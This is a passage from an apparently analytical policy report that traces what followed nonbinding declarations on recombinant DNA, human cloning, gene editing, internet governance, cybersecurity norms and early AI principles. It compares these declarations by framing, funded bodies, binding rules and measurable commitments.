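At COP28 in 2023, ITU and its partners called on technology companies to report and reduce their emissions. ITU's *Impact & Commitments* lists ten companies that signed up, none of them a large US cloud provider. At COP29 a year later, governments and other organisations backed a wider declaration on green digital technology. ITU was working on a public database of technology companies' emissions at the time. At COP30 in 2025, it was still presenting progress updates on the database, along with a new hub for governments and companies to work together.

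ITU plans to keep the Antalya pledge open for signatures until COP32, at the end of 2027, when signatories are due to review their progress for the first time. By then, ITU could publish which commitments each signatory chose and ask signatories to give a figure and a date for each one. Without that information, reviewers could not tell which signatories had kept their promises.

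## What followed declarations on biotechnology?

In a well-known biotechnology case, a nonbinding text about danger led to enforceable rules. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources and copying it inside a living cell. Sixteen months later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed safety rules that its grant recipients had to follow. Scientists and governments later issued declarations against human cloning and the editing of inherited genes, but much less followed.

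### From a scientists' letter to the NIH Guidelines

The process that led to the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research began before the Asilomar conference. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and the scientific community to hold an international meeting (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). NIH established its committee that October, and the committee first met the day after the conference ended.

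The NIH committee was therefore a response to the letter, not the conference. The letter was framed around risk, but it also contained a request to a named agency for a specific product. Either the framing or the request could explain why NIH acted so quickly.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the conference organisers (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) praised the promise of the technique but wrote mostly about its hazards. They concluded that most of the work should resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk, on a four-level scale. They advised against three kinds of experiment for the time being: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of organisms that might make harmful products.

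The NIH committee adopted a draft of this statement as interim rules at its first meeting, and NIH announced the final Guidelines on 23 June 1976. Their general principles were consistent with those of Asilomar, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). The Guidelines were also much more precise. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria and carrier DNA so weakened that the inserted genes had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. NIH also went further than the conference by forbidding the release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

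### Why researchers followed the Guidelines

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, chose guidelines over regulations. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that he wanted rules that were easy to revise and acceptable to scientists. Researchers followed the guidelines out of professional obligation and fear of losing NIH funding.

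At first the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but other federal agencies soon adopted them. A university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research also had to apply them to all such research it sponsored, whoever paid for it.

NIH used this power against Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 1980 he inserted recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approvals that his university and NIH required. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants, even though it funded research on mice. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982). Cline had also broken federal regulations on human subjects, so the case doesn't show how NIH would have punished a breach of the Guidelines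 alone.

Other cases were milder. Cook-Deegan found only one other known breach in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission. In early 1977, two researchers in San Francisco copied rat genes using carrier DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. One of them destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with certified carrier DNA, and NIH took no further action. At Harvard, a researcher lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months while investigators looked into missing paperwork, but they eventually cleared him.

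There may have been more breaches than are known. The San Francisco case became public only when a journalist at *Science* reported it about six months later.

The Guidelines fall just short of this report's definition of a binding rule, because they were neither a statute nor a regulation and applied only to institutions that accepted federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make the Guidelines law, with a few extra restrictions, in February 1977, after a review board of residents had heard more than 75 hours of testimony. By 1983 five other towns and cities, New York State, and Maryland had also made them mandatory. Britain issued national regulations in 1978, but a British working party had reported on the hazards a month before Asilomar.

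NIH's scheme was voluntary for American companies, and Talbot reports that 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, however, federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Talbot's account is more plausible, because Talbot was a senior NIH official at the time and NIH would hardly have needed a voluntary scheme if companies had no choice.

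In 1977, experts agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was harmless. NIH began relaxing the Guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. The Asilomar scientists had planned for standards to start strict and change as knowledge improved, so the weaker rules after five years were part of carrying out that plan.

### The UN declaration on cloning

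In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a child with the same genes as an existing person. The Assembly set up a committee to prepare for negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002).

Almost every government that spoke on the subject opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells. Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning* that some states feared a ban on reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of therapeutic cloning. States that wanted to pursue therapeutic cloning could not accept a ban on both.

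Late in 2004, governments gave up on a treaty on human cloning and turned to a declaration. The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 with 84 votes in favour, 34 against and 37 abstentions, so only 44% of the UN's 191 members voted for it. Its main clause calls on states to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government could read this as a total ban or as a ban on only the forms it thought conflicted with those principles.

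The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records delegates' objections to the declaration. South Korea's representative argued that "human life" meant different things in different countries and religions. The British representative could not vote for words that might imply a total ban, and said therapeutic cloning research would continue in the United Kingdom. Belgium and China said the text did not bind them. Norway, which had banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning, voted against the declaration because it saw no merit in a nonbinding text.

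The declaration created no body, budget or review. An expert group at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, recommended a treaty in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011 because neither its experts nor its member states could agree. Germany had asked for a treaty in 2001, but in 2010 it was among the governments that preferred the status quo. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a ban again in 2015, but nobody had started drafting a treaty when Langlois wrote in 2017.

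Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, but at least some did so before the 2005 declaration. Britain passed its ban in 2001. Sweden's delegate voted against the declaration and said that Sweden already planned its own law. Counting every national ban after 2005 as follow-through would therefore give the declaration too much credit.

The declaration's classification is also debatable. Its aim is to stop a practice, which fits a risk framing, but its justification is human dignity, which is closer to a rights framing. Coding it as rights-framed would remove one of the clearest failures from the risk-framed group.

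### The gene-editing summits

The human gene-editing summits more clearly concerned a physical danger. Researchers can now change a gene in a human embryo, and any children born from it may pass the change on to their descendants. Editing mistakes could harm both the children and those descendants.

Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China organised the first international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. The organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in pregnancies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. But nobody was responsible for deciding when these conditions were met or for stopping someone who ignored them.

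In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The summit's organisers condemned his work but also suggested that it was time to define a path toward clinical trials. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in March 2023, were more cautious and concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

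China acted more firmly. Its health ministry had forbidden this use of gene editing in 2003, but with weak penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. An amendment to China's criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. This binding rule does what the 2015 organisers wanted, but the scandal is a more likely cause than their statement. The amendment also covers one form of cloning, sixteen years after China voted against the UN declaration.

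The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee a few weeks after He's announcement. WHO started a registry of gene-editing trials in 2019, and in July 2021 the committee published a governance framework with recommendations on registration, reporting of unsafe research and international cooperation. The registry is a concrete institutional result, but WHO cannot require scientists to use it, and the framework is not legally binding.

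The US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials with embryos that had heritable changes, and the ban became law about two weeks after the first summit. A House spending bill had already included a version of the ban that June, so the dates alone don't show that it was a quick success for the summit.

### Why the same framing had different results

Rules followed Asilomar partly because NIH paid for the research, and scientists who wanted to continue had to accept its conditions. Chinese investigators reported that He Jiankui had raised his own money and avoided supervision, so no funder blocked his work. Neither the UN nor the academies controlled the money for most cloning or gene-editing research.

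Funders lose influence over research when they stop paying for it. For most of the period from 1980 to 1993, the US government did not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, and the work continued in private clinics. Cook-Deegan quotes a congressional research office, which concluded in 1988 that this had removed the government's most direct means of influencing the field. A ban on funding kept federal grant recipients out of the research but left everyone else free to do it.

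The community was also small enough for reputation to matter. Researchers who used recombinant DNA in the mid-1970s mostly worked at universities, competed with one another and often knew one another. According to Cook-Deegan, nearly all molecular biologists would still recognise Cline's name more than fifteen years after his experiments. Scientists in many countries can now edit genes with cheap tools, and fertility clinics are widespread.

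Scientists could also test whether recombinant organisms were dangerous and revise the rules based on the results. Compromise on cloning was harder because no experiment can decide whether a cloned embryo has the moral status of a person.

Agreement on the danger was not enough by itself, since most scientists at the gene-editing summits also believed heritable editing was unsafe. The scientists at Asilomar had a further reason to cooperate, because they had to accept strict guidelines before they could resume their own research. They also helped write the rules. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that parties tend to choose promises they can keep.

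Other institutions can sometimes enforce standards in place of a funder. Gary Marchant, a law professor, writes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) that leading journals require authors of stem cell research to show that they followed agreed standards. Marchant thinks soft law works better when it is indirectly enforced in this way and people consider it legitimate. But a journal can refuse a paper only after the experiment is over. No journal had published He Jiankui's work when he announced the twins' birth.

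One case of successful risk framing can't tell us which of these conditions mattered most, because Asilomar had all of them at once.

### UNESCO's declaration and the Oviedo Convention

UNESCO adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in November 1997. The declaration is framed around rights and includes a passage against reproductive cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *UNESCO Declarations on Bioethics and Human Rights*, the adoption was unanimous, and in 1999 UNESCO approved guidelines for implementing the declaration.

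The Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty on the same subject, came into force in December 1999. It protects patients and research subjects and forbids deliberate changes to the genes of future generations. The treaty could not have derived from UNESCO's declaration, because the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in April 1997, seven months before UNESCO adopted the declaration.

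The Council of Europe added a protocol against human cloning in January 1998. Its members had agreed to act on cloning before UNESCO voted, so the protocol doesn't count as a result of UNESCO's declaration either. By the time Langlois wrote, 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol.

UNESCO's declaration did lead to some activity. An intergovernmental committee on bioethics, with representatives from 36 states, followed in 1999, but it normally meets only every two years and is not a funded body. The staffed programme behind it dates from 1993, four years before the declaration. In 2005 the UN's legal committee voted 59 to 47, with 41 abstentions, to quote the UNESCO declaration's passage on cloning in the preamble of the cloning declaration, which is also nonbinding.

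### Bioeconomy declarations

The bioeconomy is the production of food, energy and materials from biological resources, often using biotechnology. Germany's bioeconomy advisory council hosted the first Global Bioeconomy Summit in Berlin in 2015, and others followed in 2018, 2020 and 2024. An international group of experts, rather than governments, issued the summits' communiqués, which promoted research, cooperation and better measurement. The communiqués are framed around innovation, though they also stress sustainability.

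The clearest results of the communiqués were a standing advisory council and more summits. Many governments have published bioeconomy strategies since 2015, but the United States and the EU had both published theirs by 2012. No government budget or numerical target clearly resulted from the communiqués.

Agriculture ministers got somewhat more follow-up by naming an agency. In January 2015, at a separate meeting in Berlin, 62 of them asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to coordinate international work on a sustainable bioeconomy. FAO formed a working group the next year, and Germany paid for a project on guidelines.

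Under Brazil's presidency, the G20 agreed on ten bioeconomy principles in September 2024. The G20 text describes them as voluntary and presents the bioeconomy as a route to sustainable growth. In *G20 reaches consensus and establishes high level principles on bioeconomy*, the Brazilian government expected them to serve as a basis for future discussions, a modest aim. The principles contain no budget or deadline.

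Some practical work has followed. The FAO's *Sustainable bioeconomy for agrifood systems transformation* describes a framework of existing indicators, aligned with the principles, for tracking progress in different countries and sectors. The FAO's members have also asked the organization to develop a global partnership.

The most specific promises came from an initiative called the Bioeconomy Challenge, launched around the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Its plan, published by the UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, sets targets for COP31 in November 2026:

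- at least 100 new organisations adhering to the G20 principles
- half of a draft global roadmap finished by June 2026, and a full preliminary version by COP31
- 15 members in every working group, at least 30% of them from the private sector

Each target has a date, so outsiders can check whether the organisers met it. The roadmap is a better test than the number of organisations that adhere to the voluntary principles, because an organisation can adhere without changing what it does. Even with a roadmap, the organisers would need governments to fund the work.

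## What followed declarations on the internet and cybersecurity?

The first major declarations about the internet focused mostly on opportunity, and two of them led to new bodies within about a year. One was a task force that closed in 2002. The other, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), is an annual UN meeting with a small staff that still depends on donations two decades later. Later texts about cyberattacks and terrorist content had more varied results.

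### The Okinawa Charter and its task force

The leaders of the G8 (the G7 and Russia) issued the *Okinawa Charter on Global Information Society* at their July 2000 meeting in Okinawa, Japan. It presents information technology as an engine of growth that could help poor countries skip stages of development. It scores −3.08 on the word list used for the AI summit declarations, far on the innovation side. It has 32 innovation terms and one risk term, which is part of a conference's name.

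The leaders promised little that an outsider could check, mostly using verbs like "foster", "encourage" and "promote". One of the clearer promises, to keep electronic transmissions free of customs duties, only continued a practice trade ministers had agreed on in 1998. The main exception was a Digital Opportunity Taskforce, or DOT Force, which had to report before the next summit in Genoa.

The DOT Force met that deadline, publishing its final report in May 2001, ten months after the Okinawa summit. *Digital Opportunities for All* (Rao, 2001) reviewed the report. Forty-three teams from governments, companies, nonprofits and international organisations took part in the task force. It published a framework for international policy-making in June 2002 and then disbanded (DOT Force, 2002). The World Bank and the UN Development Programme ran its secretariat, so it never had its own staff and doesn't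 count as a funded body.

Shortly before the summit, Japan had announced a package of about $15 billion over five years to close the "digital divide". Because the pledge came before the charter, it can't count as follow-through. Kakuchi (2000), in *G-8 Vows to Curb 'Digital Divide', Critics Unimpressed*, reported that activists thought poor countries had more urgent needs.

### The World Summit and the Internet Governance Forum

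The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its texts are innovation-framed because governments said they wanted everyone to be able to use information technology for development. The texts also affirm human rights.

The Geneva plan set collective, indicative targets for 2015, such as connecting villages and schools and bringing information technology within reach of more than half the world's people. Mobile networks reached most people well before 2015, but many schools and villages still had no internet connection. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) puts internet use at just over 15% of people in 2005 and 74% in 2025. Falling prices and private investment could have caused most of that rise even without the summit.

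The IGF came out of a dispute among delegates in Geneva, who could not agree on who should control the internet's system of names and addresses. The US-based organisation ICANN coordinated that system under a contract with the US government. According to the IGF, the UN Secretary-General set up a working group to prepare the subject for Tunis. Governments there left ICANN's role unchanged and asked him to convene a discussion forum. The IGF may therefore have resulted more from this deadlock than from the summit's hopeful framing.

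BTW Media's *The First Permanent IGF and the Same Old Execution Gap* (2026) summarises the mandate of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which is to discuss policy, share information, identify new issues and make recommendations where appropriate. The forum has no oversight function and no part in running the internet, and its recommendations are not binding. It first met in Athens in 2006, a year after the Tunis summit. The General Assembly extended its mandate by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015.

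The secretariat belongs to the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), but a trust fund of voluntary contributions pays for it. The host country pays most of the cost of each annual meeting. BTW Media's *The IGF Funding Ledger and the Shape of the Programme* puts the trust fund's receipts at about $3.8 million for 2006–2010 and $5.0 million for 2011–2016. The plan for 2017–2025 called for about $2.8 million a year, but the secretariat spent only about $0.8 million in 2020 and $1.1 million in 2023. Because of the shortage, it had resources to support only four year-round projects in 2025, though more groups wanted support.

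The IGF's certified accounts are the best evidence that it is a funded body. Its *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) lists $2.42 million in voluntary contributions for 2025 and $1.90 million in spending, including $1.17 million for staff.

### What the UN decided in December 2025

On 17 December 2025, at the twenty-year review of the World Summit, the General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum. It called for "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape* noted that nobody asked for a vote. The United States still objected to several passages, including a mention of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

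According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), UN officials told the Assembly that carrying out the whole resolution would cost $1,429,100, of which DESA needed $1,266,400, including funding for six posts. They added that this depended on the UN having enough cash.

On paper, DESA's share is more than the forum spent on staff in 2025. But the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting DESA convened in April 2026 expected the regular UN budget to cover only part of the forum's costs, with other sources still paying for most of its staff, premises and activities. The UN was also short of money. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the budget was $270 million smaller than the year before and that staff posts were cut by almost 19%.

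CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* reports that ICANN's board approved a one-time contribution after the forum became permanent. The US$1 million is more than half of what the forum spent in 2025. According to BTW Media, ICANN wanted the money to go only to the secretariat's operations and not to a proposed advocacy role. The Assembly no longer has to renew the forum's mandate, but the forum still needs donors, who can attach conditions.

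### The UN norms for states in cyberspace

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams, and it should respond when another state asks for help. The experts wanted to reduce threats to international peace, so the text is risk-framed.

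The UN took ten years to settle on a permanent body. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, and from 2019 two rival UN groups worked on the subject, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. A later working group, open to every member state, finished in July 2025 after four years and agreed to set up the UN's first permanent mechanism on international cybersecurity (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). Even the mechanism's long official title reflects political compromises, according to interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*.

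Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that the mechanism elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as its chair. But an early meeting ended without agreement on a provisional agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The mechanism makes all its decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, so a single government can block one.

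The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in July 2026. Russia called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), instead emphasises practical steps to strengthen security.

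The mechanism does not count as a funded body because national delegates do the work and the UN's existing disarmament office supports them. The norms have not led to any binding rule either. The working group launched one practical tool in 2024, a directory of national contacts whom governments can call during a cyber incident.

### The Paris Call and the Christchurch Call

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the Internet Governance Forum in Paris in November 2018. Its nine principles include protecting elections and critical infrastructure. More than 1,000 governments, companies and other organisations have endorsed it. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not.

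The Paris Call has no numerical targets and has not led to a funded body. Its supporters formed working groups, which published reports in 2021, and France has led the effort. In 2024 France and Britain began separate talks on commercial hacking tools, which relate to one of the Call's nine principles. Those talks led in 2025 to another nonbinding text, a voluntary code of practice for governments.

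The Christchurch Call responded to a specific attack. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Macron and Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, persuaded 17 governments, the European Commission and eight technology companies to promise to act against terrorist content online. The companies agreed to report regularly on what they removed, a promise outsiders can check, though they set no date for the first report.

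About a year after the Christchurch Call, an existing industry project became an independent, funded body. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 as a joint project. In September 2019 they announced that it would become an independent organisation, and in 2020 it got its first executive director. Its member companies pay for it. In 2024, five years after the Call, New Zealand and France moved coordination of the Call from New Zealand officials to a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, which relies on outside donations.

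Binding rules are harder to credit to the Christchurch Call. Australia passed a law on violent online material in April 2019, a month before the Call, and the European Commission had proposed its regulation on terrorist content in 2018. New Zealand strengthened its own law in 2021, but the Christchurch attack itself gave it enough reason to do so.

### The Declaration for the Future of the Internet

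In April 2022 the United States, the EU and about 30 other partners issued the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. They affirmed an open, global internet that respects human rights, so the declaration is best classified as rights-framed.

Little has followed the declaration. The European Commission and the Czech government held a conference on it in Prague that November, and the EU later funded a related research project. Neither is a funded body. EU negotiators agreed on the Digital Services Act, a major law on online platforms, five days before the declaration, so the act can't be a result of it.

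| Text | Framing | Funded body | Binding rule | Measurable commitment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa Charter (2000) | Innovation | None, only a temporary task force | None | A report before the next summit, kept in ten months | Participants, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme |
| World Summit (2003, 2005) | Innovation | IGF secretariat, one year after Tunis | None | Collective targets for 2015, partly met | Mostly voluntary donors |
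| UN norms (2015) | Risk | None, but a permanent forum after ten years | None | None | The UN, through an existing office |
| Paris Call (2018) | Risk | None | None | None | Mainly France and other supporters |
| Christchurch Call (2019) | Risk | Independent industry body after about one year, foundation after five | None clearly linked | Regular company reports, with no start date | Technology companies and other donors |
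| Declaration for the Future of the Internet (2022) | Rights | None | None | None | The EU, for one project |

The two innovation-framed texts each proposed a specific body, and both bodies started work within about a year. The 2015 norms and the Paris Call did not propose a specific permanent body. This difference could explain the faster results even if framing had no effect.

### Bodies that last and bodies that change conduct

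The IGF has clearly survived, but it is hard to show that it has changed what governments or companies do. According to the IGF, more than 9,000 people took part in its 2025 programme, and the General Assembly counted more than 170 national, regional and youth forums on the same model, so people evidently find the format useful. But in *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026), who know the forum well, report that many of the decision-makers it hopes to influence don't know about its work. BTW Media adds that the IGF has no common record of whom each recommendation was for and how they responded. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a later policy that resembles a recommendation resulted from it or would have happened anyway.

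The UN norms have survived too, but states have not always followed them. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A Russian expert had helped write the norms, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. One violation doesn't prove the norms have no effect, because we can't count the attacks that governments decided against. Governments also cite the norms when they publicly blame one another, which may help deter attacks.

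There is better evidence of changed conduct after the Christchurch Call. Facebook did not stop the 2019 broadcast of the Christchurch attack while it was live. When a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast his attack on Twitch in May 2022, Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots. Twitch belongs to Amazon, which had joined the Call. Copies still spread widely on other sites, and Twitch also had advertisers and new laws to consider.

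The Declaration for the Future of the Internet is easier to test because its signatories promised not to shut down the internet. Senegal signed it in 2022 and cut mobile internet access in 2023 and again in February 2024, during political unrest.

### Why the UN cybercrime convention doesn't count

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which requires its parties to criminalize certain acts and help one another collect electronic evidence. The treaty shares a subject with several earlier declarations, but that is not enough to show that it came from any of them. It looks like a case of hardening because the 2015 norms encourage states to cooperate against cybercrime and the Paris Call condemns malicious activity online. However, it could also be attributed to an innovation-framed declaration, since the World Summit's Tunis text called for cybercrime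 laws too.

A researcher can check such a claim by asking:

- Did work on the later text begin after the earlier one, counting from the first proposal rather than the date of adoption?
- Does the later text, or the decision that started its negotiation, cite the earlier one?
- Do the two share distinctive wording that does not appear in older texts?
- Did the same governments or officials promote both?

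The convention does badly on most of these tests. Russia and other governments were pressing for a UN cybercrime treaty in 2010, five years before the norms. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start formal negotiations. France, Britain and the United States voted against, although France had launched the Paris Call 13 months earlier.

Much of the convention's wording comes from the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime and from UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. The convention is about prosecuting criminals, while the norms are mainly about what states do to one another. The norms also came through the UN committee on disarmament, whereas the cybercrime resolution came through the committee on social and human rights questions.

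The UN's permanent cybersecurity mechanism does much better on the same questions. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly created it by endorsing the report of a working group whose job included developing the norms. Its official title repeats the phrase "responsible State behaviour", and norms are a standing part of its agenda.

The Okinawa Charter, which has a paragraph urging action against cybercrime, could not have prompted the Budapest Convention. The convention opened for signature 16 months after the charter, but Council of Europe experts had begun drafting it in 1997.

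Crediting the UN convention to the 2015 norms or the Paris Call would make it the only treaty in this field attributed to a risk-framed text, and crediting it to both would count it twice. The convention needs 40 ratifications to come into force, and until then it would not count as a binding rule even if one of those texts had led to it. If the negotiating records showed that a delegation proposed a particular article by citing the 2015 norms, and that the others accepted it, a researcher could credit the norms with that article but not with the whole treaty.

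## What followed the AI principles of 2017 to 2022?

Governments, companies and researchers had published hundreds of nonbinding texts on AI before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Some of the Act's wording comes from these texts. It is much harder to show that any of them caused the Act, because many of the officials who wrote it had also worked on the earlier texts.

### What the largest database records

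Researchers at Arizona State University compiled the largest list of these texts. *Soft law 2.0* explains that they included any text that fitted the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, of which 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were sets of principles. The rest were mostly technical standards, professional codes and partnerships, along with 12 voluntary moratoriums or bans. Only 20 of the texts dated from 2001 to 2014, and about 90% appeared between 2017 and 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

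The researchers described each text with 14 variables, including its type, its year, where it came from and who started it. They also labelled passages with 15 themes and 78 sub-themes. Education and the displacement of workers was the most common theme, with 815 passages, and 43% of the texts mentioned transparency in general terms. These labels show which subjects a text covers, but not whether it presents them as dangers or opportunities, so comparing framings would require coding the texts again.

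The researchers also noted whether each text described a way to carry it out, such as staff training, a budget, a committee or checks by an outside organisation. Gary Marchant, who worked on the database, wrote in his Carnegie Council article that about two-thirds of the texts had no such public mechanism. That agrees with the Brookings figure of about 30% that mentioned one.

These figures describe how organisations designed their texts, not what happened later. An organisation may have had a mechanism that it didn't publish, or may never have used the one it described. Organisations can also drop their promises. The AI principles that Google published in 2018, which are in the database, ruled out AI for weapons, but the company dropped that promise in 2025, after the database ends.

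### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at the same Californian centre where biologists had met in 1975. The participants agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. The short preamble mentions only the benefits of AI, but many of the principles concern dangers, such as systems that rapidly improve themselves or an arms race in autonomous weapons. Its framing is therefore best classified as mixed.

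Thousands of people signed the principles, but few institutional results followed. In 2018, California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution supporting them. The institute awarded a second round of grants for AI safety research that year, but it had been funding such research since 2015.

Unlike the biologists in 1974, the people who wrote the 2017 principles did not assign a task to any agency, and most of them had no control over other researchers' funding.

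### The 2018 European declaration and its spending targets

On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia had joined by July. The signatories agreed to work together on Europe's competitiveness in AI research and deployment, and on social, economic, ethical and legal questions, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Most of the planned cooperation concerned research centres, funding and the exchange of views, so the declaration is framed largely around innovation.

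The Commission published an AI strategy 15 days after the declaration and a Coordinated Plan with the member states in December. Unlike the declaration, both documents had spending targets, which outsiders could check.

But the Commission had planned the strategy before anyone signed the declaration. EU leaders had asked it for a European approach to AI in October 2017. According to Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence*, the EU's digital commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, said on the day of the signing that the declaration confirmed that the Commission's three existing priorities matched what member states wanted. In an annex to the December plan, the Commission wrote that the plan built on the declaration, but also that it was responding to a request endorsed by EU leaders. The declaration probably helped the Commission bring governments into a programme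 it would have started anyway.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reviewed the results in May 2024. The table combines its findings with figures from the Commission's reply and from Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

| Target set in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| €1.5 billion of EU money in 2018–2020 | Nearly met |
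| €1 billion of EU money a year in 2021–2027 | For 2021–2022, about €1.4 billion according to the auditors and over €3 billion according to the Commission |
| €20 billion of public and private money in 2018–2020 | No proper EU-wide monitoring |
| €20 billion of public and private money a year over the next decade | Unclear how much each country would contribute |

The auditors blamed a €600 million shortfall in 2021 and 2022 on delays to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had beaten the target, counting money mobilised through calls for proposals in two programmes. It had also started tagging the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe. The two were probably counting different projects or different stages of spending. A target needs to define what counts toward it, as well as set an amount and a date.

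Other results were also mixed. The Commission credited the Coordinated Plan for the national AI strategies that 23 member states had adopted, although several governments had announced national initiatives before the declaration. The auditors found that EU spending on AI research had grown, but that the Commission had not attracted much more private money and that its coordination with member states had limited effects.

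Member states later agreed that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark", according to a document described in Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*. Researchers who checked only whether governments had met the old targets would miss that governments no longer considered them useful.

### The OECD principles and the bodies around them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 as a recommendation with no legal force. Their framing is mixed, since they cover safety and accountability as well as economic growth, and come with advice to governments on investing in AI and preparing workers for it. All 38 OECD members and eight other governments have endorsed the recommendation, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

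The G20 issued its own nonbinding principles a month later, based on the OECD's. This brought in governments outside the OECD, including China and Russia, but the result was another declaration.

In February 2020 the OECD opened an online AI Policy Observatory. By 2025 it listed more than 900 national policies and initiatives in over 80 countries, which Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes as "aligned with the OECD AI Principles". That alignment doesn't show that the principles caused the policies. For example, the observatory's entry for the EU's Coordinated Plan lists an OECD principle on inclusive growth that the plan addresses, but the plan is five months older than the principles. The observatory is useful for finding policies, but researchers have to check the dates and origins themselves.

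The observatory clearly came out of the OECD's work on AI, but staff of an existing organisation run it, so it may not count as a funded body.

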